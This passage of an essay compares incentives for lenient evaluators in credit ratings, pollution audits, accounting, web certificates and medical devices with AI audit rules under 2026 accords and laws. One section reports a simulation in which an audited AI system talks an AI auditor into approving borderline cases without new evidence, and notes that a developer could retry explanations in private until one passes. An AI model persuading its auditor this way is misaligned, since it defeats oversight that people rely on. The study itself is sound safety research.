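The published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020), reports that S&P's easier standards coincided with a partial recovery in the number of deals it rated. This does not prove that leniency won the deals, because S&P might have regained some of the work anyway as memories of the failed deal faded. The study also follows only one agency in one market, and without later defaults it can show only that S&P had become more generous than its rivals, whose ratings could have been too low.

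The case is still a problem for the argument from reputation, because some investors noticed the change. One told Reuters in 2012 that S&P seemed to be trying to "buy market share". Issuers who read such complaints could still hire S&P if enough other investors would buy the securities, and one investor's distrust might make little difference to that. S&P's original offence was also ambiguous, because it had used a faulty procedure but upset the deal by withdrawing the ratings once it discovered the fault. An evaluator that expects to lose clients for correcting its mistakes has a reason not to disclose them.

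### Small agencies and private credit

The same worry has arisen more recently about private credit, meaning loans to companies from investment funds and other lenders outside the public bond market. American life insurers hold many of these loans. Regulators base the amount of capital an insurer must hold partly on the loans' ratings, so an insurer may welcome a generous rating even though it is the investor.

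In 2025 researchers at the Bank for International Settlements warned that insurers' growing reliance on smaller rating agencies could lead to inflated ratings, because these agencies may have an incentive to be generous to win business. Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American insurance regulators coordinate, compared private ratings with their own assessments and found that the private ratings were higher on average.

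A gap of this kind does not establish which side is right. Nobody could say the agencies had been lenient until the loans defaulted more often than their ratings implied, which could take years. Many of the ratings are also confidential, so outsiders cannot easily compare agencies. A small agency could therefore gain a lot of business before anyone knew how accurate its ratings were.

### Which of these markets AI resembles

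An AI developer may want a strict evaluator, as a strong insurer does, or a lenient one, as a New York driver does. If it sells models to hospitals, or needs cover from an insurance company that reads audits closely, a strict evaluator's approval may win it business. If it only has to show that it has hired an auditor, as under the White House accord, the most lenient one will do. The same developer can be in both positions, because some customers read audits more carefully than others.

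A newcomer's best strategy also depends on the evaluators already in the market. S&P could win strong insurers by being stricter because A.M. Best's grades were so broad. In AI, METR and Apollo Research already publish findings and warnings that developers may not welcome, so a new firm that wants developers' business may have more room to compete by being more lenient. Large accounting and consulting firms bring reputations from other work, as S&P did. Those reputations could make the firms careful, or could lead readers to trust their AI audits before they have shown they can do them well.

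The number of clients matters as much as the number of evaluators. If three evaluators shared the six developers in the accord equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its income from this work if one left. A New York garage risks far less by failing a single car, but garages still became more lenient when they had rivals nearby. S&P's greater generosity towards frequent issuers of property securities also suggests that evaluators are more lenient when they have more to lose from a single client.

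Covitz and Harrison's result is a reason not to assume that large clients always get favours. But the agencies in their study rated nearly all public corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid, so a large borrower could not escape a bad rating by leaving the agency. An AI developer has more freedom to avoid an evaluator, as Anthropic did when it bypassed AISI with Mythos 5.1.

Switching evaluators can still take time, because another group would have to learn what METR's staff inside Anthropic already know. This may protect METR from losing its access over one unwelcome finding. Garages that failed luxury cars had similar protection, because the owners were reluctant to switch. The protection is weaker for an evaluator that only sends questions to a finished model for a few days, because a developer can easily replace it.

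Companies can also lose business by keeping a discredited evaluator if their customers care about accuracy, as some of Delve's former customers seem to have decided. In AI, this can happen only if customers learn that the evaluator was wrong. A strict evaluator could help by testing public models without being hired, as S&P did with its free ratings of insurers. It would still need developers' permission to examine unreleased models, so its free work could not cover some of the riskiest systems.

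## Which rules have made evaluators more accurate

Clients can reward lenient evaluators with more work, as New York's drivers and some bond issuers did. A rule can weaken the incentive to be lenient by changing who picks the evaluator, who pays it, who checks its work or what it loses when it is wrong. Most such rules followed a scandal and came with other reforms, so it is hard to tell what each one achieved. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

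### Random assignment and back-checks in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their approval every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval for a false report.

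Nobody involved thought the system worked. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably making up some of their readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a sample of 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones.

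Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random fifth of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

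Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also visited some plants that were still audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' readings within the limit over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

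Particulates are the soot and dust in chimney smoke. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. Auditors under the old rules reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the maximum, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who hadn't measured anything could write down a passing figure. Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

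Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were. Some may have cleaned up for the audit, which would have made an honest auditor look dishonest. But the gap nearly disappeared at plants under the new rules, which had the same warning.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, up from nine in the first. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore cannot explain the improvement. This is the strongest evidence so far that leniency comes from how evaluators get their work and their money, which means that replacing all of these firms might not have solved Gujarat's problem.

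The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly by releasing cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's enforcement pattern explains why. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report and little reason to change. Similarly, accurate AI audits would probably change developers' behaviour only if a customer, insurer or regulator was ready to act on them.

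Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on new equipment, and produced benefits of about $7,300. They call these figures tentative because the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Why the parts of the Gujarat reform are hard to separate

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. There were too few plants to test each one separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but not back-checked, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If they were back-checked but not randomly assigned, they would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose whom to hire. With random assignment at the old price, auditors could not have afforded the measurements.

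Reports improved in the first year, before accuracy affected anyone's pay. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by another 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but they started for everyone at once, just as the researchers were also assigning auditors for the new year. The higher fee was probably not much of a reward by itself, since it exceeded the usual price by about 21,000 rupees, while doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it.

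A bad product damages an evaluator's reputation only once it fails in public, but a back-check can expose a false report within days, even if nobody has been harmed. When checkers repeat only one in five readings, an auditor who invents ten still has an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated.

Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. The plant still pays for the audit, but the fee is fixed and the plant no longer chooses the auditor. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

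In a back-check of an AI audit, a second group would repeat a sample of the first group's tests on the same version of the model. The two groups would first have to agree on how to score the answers. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, so a back-checker who used a different rule could accuse an honest evaluator of leniency. Gujarat had a legal limit and standard instruments, so its auditors could not blame a discrepancy on different scoring rules.

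Random assignment also needs a pool of competent evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but very few groups can assess the most advanced AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year when it needs time to learn a client's business. A longer assignment would suit METR's work inside Anthropic better than a new evaluator for every model.

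### Changing only who pays

The history of credit ratings helps separate the effect of who pays an evaluator from the effect of who chooses it. Moody's started charging borrowers instead of investors in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment systems.

In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were still paying S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, and the difference disappeared. The higher ratings saved a typical borrower about $51,000 a year in interest.

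S&P may have been too strict before 1974, so its higher ratings afterward were not necessarily less accurate. But its ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern is hard to explain unless the fees had some influence.

Investor-paid ratings have since returned on a small scale through Egan-Jones, an American agency that sells its ratings to investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that once Egan-Jones began to cover a company, S&P's ratings of that company followed its credit risk more closely. Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite when Fitch, which borrowers pay, gained business. A borrower unhappy with S&P could turn to Fitch, but it could not hire Egan-Jones to give it a higher rating. Investors could also use Egan-Jones's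 rating to see when S&P's was too generous. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have picked companies that everyone was learning more about anyway.

Changing who pays the evaluator does not guarantee accuracy. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared four agencies and found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Investors can want inflated ratings too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which helps investors who want those yields but must hold extra capital against low-rated bonds. This supports Partnoy's warning about rules that make a rating valuable whether or not it is accurate.

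Investor-paid agencies also struggle to make enough money to survive. In Bongaerts's model (*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, 2019), they produce more accurate ratings but never take over the market, partly because other investors benefit from the information without paying. They also repeat some of the work issuer-paid agencies have already done, so society can end up worse off. Even so, people keep returning to the idea after scandals. Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025) reports that Chinese agencies are testing investor-paid ratings after several top-rated companies defaulted.

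For AI, Xia's result suggests that a second evaluator paid by someone else can improve the first one's work, even if the second is no better at the job. An insurer could pay for the second evaluation. The developer would still have to give the insurer's evaluator access, whereas Egan-Jones could rate a company from public information.

### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron and other accounting scandals, the US Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors but created a public regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the auditors' work. Since 2003, the PCAOB has inspected firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. These inspections replaced a system in which accounting firms reviewed one another, much as firms that issue SOC 2 reports still do.

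In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) studied whether inspecting auditors made investors trust company accounts more. When a company announces unexpectedly high or low profits, its share price should move further if investors believe the figures. The researchers measured this movement over the three days around each announcement. They compared American companies with foreign ones whose shares also traded in the United States but whose auditors did not yet face inspection.

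Once the PCAOB began inspecting audit firms, share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to a profit surprise of the same size, so news that would previously have moved a share by 5% now moved it by nearly 6%. Other reforms took effect in the same period, so the researchers also looked at small audit firms, which the PCAOB first inspected in different years. The response to their clients' profit surprises grew as the firms came under inspection. The increase was also not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, the companies with the most reason to reassure investors after Enron.

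This is unusually direct evidence about credibility, and it suggests that investors trusted auditors as a group more after someone started checking them. But investors can be wrong about how good audits are, and two of the three researchers had worked with the PCAOB, although it did not fund the study.

Separate evidence suggests that the auditors' behaviour changed. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors had clients on American stock exchanges. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compared these auditors with foreign ones that the PCAOB could inspect. The two groups had been similar before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also appeared to manipulate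 their profits less.

The fall in manipulation makes it less likely that the extra warnings came from nervous auditors issuing too many. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that inspected foreign firms also did better audits for clients with no American listing, which are outside the PCAOB's remit. An inspection may lead a firm to change its training and methods, which affect all its work. Gujarat's auditors reported honestly at some plants and dishonestly at others, but they too seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old rules once a back-check showed that checkers might visit those plants.

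Inspection is slow and leaves the original conflict of interest in place. Critics in 2010 called the PCAOB secretive and weak. In June 2026, its chair set out plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Its staff reported that audit quality kept improving in 2025 at many of the firms it inspected (Bramwell (2026), *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), though the PCAOB was partly judging its own success.

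Some people have proposed an inspector of AI auditors. It would need to see the evidence that developers now remove from public reports, so that it could tell the public whether an evaluator's conclusion followed from that evidence.

### Making evaluators pay for their mistakes

A government could also let people who relied on a bad assessment sue the evaluator. In July 2010, after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the SEC to punish them. Its supporters expected it to make ratings more accurate.

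In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang examined 26,625 rating announcements for American corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012. After allowing for changes in companies' finances, they found that the odds of a rating below investment grade were 1.19 times as high after the Act. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% before the Act to 0.65% afterwards, and the average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.5% to 1.2%.

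They attribute this to one-sided penalties. An agency may be sued for giving a good rating to a company that defaults, but it is unlikely to be sued for giving a poor rating to one that survives. Suppose an evaluator loses 100 when it passes a product that later fails, and 5 in goodwill when it rejects a sound one. It does best to reject any product with more than about a 5% chance of failure. If a new law raises the first loss to 400, the evaluator will reject any product with more than about a 1.2% chance. The rejected group then includes many fairly safe products, so readers learn less from a rejection.

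Dimitrov and colleagues also found that the odds of a "false warning" were 1.84 times as high after the Act. This is weaker evidence than investors' muted response to downgrades, because the researchers count a warning as false if a bond rated below investment grade doesn't default within a year. Very few such bonds default that quickly, so almost any cut in ratings will produce more false warnings. The economy was also recovering after the Act, which may have affected how investors responded to downgrades, although the researchers adjusted for it.

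The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had little business, and where Moody's and S&P therefore had more future profit to protect by maintaining their reputations. That had been a reason to expect more accurate ratings, but once the law penalized only optimistic ratings, the agencies seem to have protected themselves by rating more pessimistically where they had the most to lose.

The Dodd-Frank Act also harmed some borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. Another part of the Act would have made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings in official documents for new securities, so the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. The market for securities backed by loans froze, and the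 SEC then suspended the requirement to disclose ratings in the documents for those securities.

An AI evaluator that could be ruined by one missed danger might likewise warn about every model, or decline to assess the riskiest ones. Its reports would no longer be lenient, but they would still be inaccurate. A penalty for false alarms would help, though people would rarely find out that a model reported as dangerous was safe. The Gujarat bonus avoided this problem because it depended on a second measurement, which could check a report without waiting for an accident.

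### Logging every certificate and expelling careless issuers

A secure website shows the visitor's browser a certificate confirming that the site controls its web address. Browsers accept certificates from dozens of companies, called certificate authorities, and for a long time any of them could issue a certificate for any site without the owner's knowledge. Even if a bank bought its certificate from the strictest authority, a criminal could get a false one from the most careless authority and use it to steal customers' passwords.

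The weak-link account, the worst case for AI certificates, therefore describes this market fairly well. If 60 authorities each have a 1% chance of a serious lapse in a year, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them will endanger everybody.

In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found signs that someone had used the Google certificate to spy on about 300,000 internet connections, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in but didn't disclose it. The fraud was discovered in late August because Google's browser, Chrome, had a list of the few authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

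Most websites had no such protection, so Google engineers proposed that certificate authorities record every certificate in public logs. The logs use cryptography to reveal any attempt to delete or alter an entry. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new public certificates that come without proof that they were logged. A careless authority can still issue a false certificate, but the site's owner can now find it in the logs.

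Through the logs, Google discovered in 2015 that Symantec, a much larger authority, had issued certificates for Google's web addresses that Google had never requested. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30% of the valid certificates on the web. Symantec said its staff had made the unrequested certificates for testing. It first reported 23 test certificates and later found many more. In 2017 Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to properly supervise the issuing of at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that the true number was 127 and that no one had been harmed. Google withdrew Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates in stages until October 2018, to give websites time to replace them, and Symantec sold the business.

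Browser makers expelled Entrust for less dramatic faults, and nobody had to show that an attacker had used a false Entrust certificate. Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates later that year, because Entrust had repeatedly broken rules and been slow to correct its mistakes. Existing certificates kept working until they expired. Mozilla and Apple also withdrew their trust, and Entrust sold its public certificate business in 2025.

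Browser makers can do this because they act for billions of users who never look at a certificate, and certificate authorities cannot sell certificates that browsers reject. But browser makers can have conflicts of interest too. Google issues certificates itself, so it was judging competitors, although other browser makers agreed with it, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation.

A public log could record each AI assessment when the developer commissions it, including assessments the developer later abandons. This would expose ratings shopping without revealing dangerous details. It would be less useful for detecting lenient reports, because nobody can tell from a log entry whether a model is safe. Google, by contrast, could recognize a bad certificate at once because it knew it had not requested it. AI also has no equivalent of the browser, which blocks bad certificates automatically.

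### Whether AI auditors would be harder to sway

Evaluators have begun to give some of their work to AI agents. These agents could still be open to persuasion, even though they don't need a client's fees or hope for a job at the company they assess. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a simulation in which one AI system had to justify a decision, such as approving a purchase or certifying a model for release, and another audited it.

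The test used 150 borderline cases in which the evidence did not quite meet the policy. The auditor gave a private first verdict, and in most versions the audited system could reply before the final verdict. In about 12% of cases, the auditor first objected, then approved the decision without receiving new evidence, often with caveats. A reminder to stay independent and ignore polished explanations reduced this to 4%. The remaining failures all involved disclosures in model cards, especially when the audited system could read the auditor's full reasoning and tailor its reply to the unresolved question.

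When the audited system had no chance to reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. If the true rate of wrong approvals had been 12%, this would have happened by chance only about 4% of the time, so the replies probably made a difference. But this is one blogger's experiment with unnamed models, and someone had to decide what counted as new evidence. It also tested the effect of persuasion rather than payment, so it does not show whether AI auditors are more or less independent than people.

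Even a small weakness in an AI auditor could matter if a developer has its own copy. The developer could try different explanations in private and submit only the one that worked, whereas a human auditor would notice a client who came back ten times with a slightly different explanation. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 72% of the time. The company that supplies the AI auditor would also still want developers' business, and could choose the auditor's instructions to suit them.

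However, AI auditors would be easier to back-check. An inspector could give the same auditor hundreds of planted cases with known answers, which no human firm would have time for. The inspector would have to keep these cases secret and test the version of the auditor that the developer used.

### What strictness cost in medical devices

In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. In the European Union, private certifiers called notified bodies decide whether such devices may go on sale, and manufacturers choose and pay them. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each one.

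TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too and that its task did not include testing the implants. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. A French appeal court later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Patients had probably assumed the certificate covered much more than it did, as with TRUSTe's web seal.

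The EU responded by tightening the rules for certifiers. From 2013, experts from other member states and the European Commission joined national authorities in examining certifiers. A 2017 regulation required every certifier to reapply for approval and to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. It also required more clinical evidence for many devices. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

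When the new rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 certifiers had approval under them. By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 older certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Some manufacturers planned to withdraw products because the new assessment would cost more than the sales were worth. Heart specialists warned that they could lose devices for children with rare defects, because the market for those devices is very small.

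In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest medical devices and 2028 for most others. The stricter rules had reduced the number of certifiers faster than the remaining ones could expand, so thousands of devices stayed on sale under the certificates that the reform was meant to replace. It is hard to estimate how many patients the stricter checks have protected, because the injuries prevented by a certifier's refusal are not recorded.

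There are so few AI evaluators that they are even less able to handle a sudden rise in demand, and a new model can be out of date before a medical-style review is finished. A government that demanded thorough audits immediately would have to delay releases, make exceptions, or accept less experienced evaluators.

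## What AI laws, accords and standards do about lenient evaluators

In other markets, reforms made evaluators more accurate by changing who picks the evaluator, who pays it, who checks its work or who can expel it. AI rules can differ on the same points, and on how much of the result readers can see. Most AI rules now in force let the developer choose its evaluator, and few give anyone the power to remove a bad one.

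### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Developers should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should then assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

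Under these terms the developer picks the evaluator and presumably pays it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors and has no legal force. Nobody outside the company is assigned to check the auditor's work. The report goes to the board, and none of the four layers includes publishing it, so customers may learn only that an audit took place.

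Stan reports that in December the companies agreed that each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. The companies set no deadline for the auditor to finish.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle what the auditors will check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes what they will check as "minimum internal standards", so each developer could set its own. If a developer's standards are weak, even an honest auditor might only be able to confirm that the developer met them. The auditor's task is also unclear. The accord asks for an assessment of whether controls work, while the December statement has the auditor "monitor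 model safety", which is a much bigger job.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing any of this. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims. In 2014 the commission accused TRUSTe, the web-seal company, of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The commission can take that kind of action against an evaluator that lies about its work, but not against one that openly does very little.

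Two people from companies that sell audits have asked for stricter terms. Desai, who runs Schellman, thinks a firm that helped design a developer's controls should face scrutiny if it then assesses them. Desai also wants readers to be told what an assessment left out, and evaluators to be able to stand by a finding when the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, writing for Federal News Network, likewise wants rules for auditors under the accord.

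The gaps they describe are real, but both companies could gain from the remedy. If a rule defined a qualified auditor by experience with security and financial controls, Schellman and A-LIGN would probably qualify easily, while a small group that understands AI models better might not. Desai partly allows for this by saying that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

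### Bills in Congress and a law in Illinois

Three proposals in Congress would give evaluations an official reader. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in how much they leave to the developer:

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
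|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

It matters that an official reads evaluators' reports, because Gujarat's factories cut pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on a bad report. But a licensing system that accepted private evaluators' reports would also create the danger Partnoy described in credit ratings, that companies would buy certificates even if nobody believed them. The SAFE AI draft reduces this danger because its evaluators work for the government and do not need to win clients. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress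 had passed the draft this month.

Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, under which evaluators would need no licence, so the government could not discipline them by revoking one. The draft would also let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A reasonable argument against licences is that they can protect established firms from better newcomers, as White warned about rating agencies. But Anthropic would be one of the companies under evaluation, so it has an interest in how much power evaluators and regulators get.

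Even a licensed evaluator depends on what the developer has written down. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act should require records made at the time of each decision, as well as truly independent verification. A developer that writes its explanation only after an auditor asks can choose the explanation that looks best.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump also opposes federal legislation on the subject.

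Illinois already has a law that requires an audit of AI developers. Bramwell (2026), in the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". If that is right, Illinois will have to decide whether to wait for competent auditors or accept whoever offers to do the work. Europe's medical device regulators faced the same choice when too few certifiers met their new rules, and they postponed the deadlines.

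### The European Union's two routes

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can show that they comply. Its safety chapter asks them to test their models themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them.

The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early, for example through a public call, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible when there are so few evaluators, since it gives a developer less reason to hire an incompetent one just to comply. But the developer judges who is qualified, and it may count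 fewer people as qualified if it expects criticism.

Under the code, the developer still picks the evaluator. The developer sends its full report on the model to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, but the public gets a summary at most. Nobody keeps a list of approved evaluators from which a careless one could be removed. The code binds only developers that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

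Under the Act's second route, the developer neither picks the evaluator nor pays it a fee. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission evaluated a sample of models that private evaluators had already approved, this would be close to Gujarat's back-checks. The Act does not require such a programme, though, and evaluating models only after an accident would deter leniency much less.

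### New York City's compulsory audits

Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or staff unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, and then compares the groups:

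*impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group*

If the tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Two auditors with the same data should get the same answer, which leaves less room for leniency than a judgement about whether a model might deceive people. But the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low one. The calculation also leaves out age and disability, so an honest audit could report excellent ratios for a tool that rejected nearly every applicant over 50.

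The employer or the company that sells the tool chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped develop or sell the tool, and must not have a direct financial interest in the employer or the seller, but does not need a licence. The rules do not require the published summary to name the auditor, so applicants may be unable to avoid tools that a lenient firm has approved.

So far, missing audits have been a bigger problem than lenient ones. Soon after enforcement began, researchers from Cornell University and elsewhere had students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in a decision, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that dislikes its audit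 result could conclude that the law never applied and keep the result private.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants are poorly placed to complain because they seldom know that a tool rejected them. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone helpline, three-quarters of their calls about these tools did not reach the right place.

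Frontier developers are easier to watch than thousands of employers, so a regulator would notice if one of them had no audit. But a developer could still decide that its riskiest model falls outside the rule.

### Standards that evaluators and accountants have written

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. If many evaluators insisted on these conditions, a developer would find it harder to get weaker ones by switching evaluators. The standard is less useful for judging how thorough an evaluation was, because an evaluator can have full independence and good access and still do careless work. Developers could also hire an evaluator who ignores the standard, unless customers or regulators specifically asked for it.

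The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has taken a more commercial approach with AIUC, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents. Their joint offering, which Desai calls a promising step, combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents. The offering includes technical tests every quarter, which partly addresses the problem that a certificate can remain valid after the system it describes has changed. If a company changed its agent at a random time between tests, the new version would be tested about six weeks later on average, compared with six months under yearly testing.

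The link with insurance could also encourage accuracy, for the same reason that insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories. But a company that earns money from certification has a reason to want more certificates, and the client still chooses and pays its auditor. The institute's peer reviews cover the accountants' part of the work, though the institute tightened them for SOC 2 only this year. AIUC-1 is also aimed at agents that businesses buy, so it does not replace an assessment of whether a developer could lose control of its most advanced models.

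| | Who picks and pays | Who checks the evaluator | Who can expel it | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer picks; payment not specified | Nobody outside the company | Nobody | Possibly only that an audit took place |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer picks; payment not specified | The Commission can test the model again | Nobody | A summary at most |
| New York City | Employer or seller of the tool | Nobody routinely | Nobody | Selection rates and impact ratios |
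| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Client | Peer reviewers, for the accounting work | The accountants' institute, for its own members | A certificate, and a report on request |

### How graded levels could separate weak audits from strong ones

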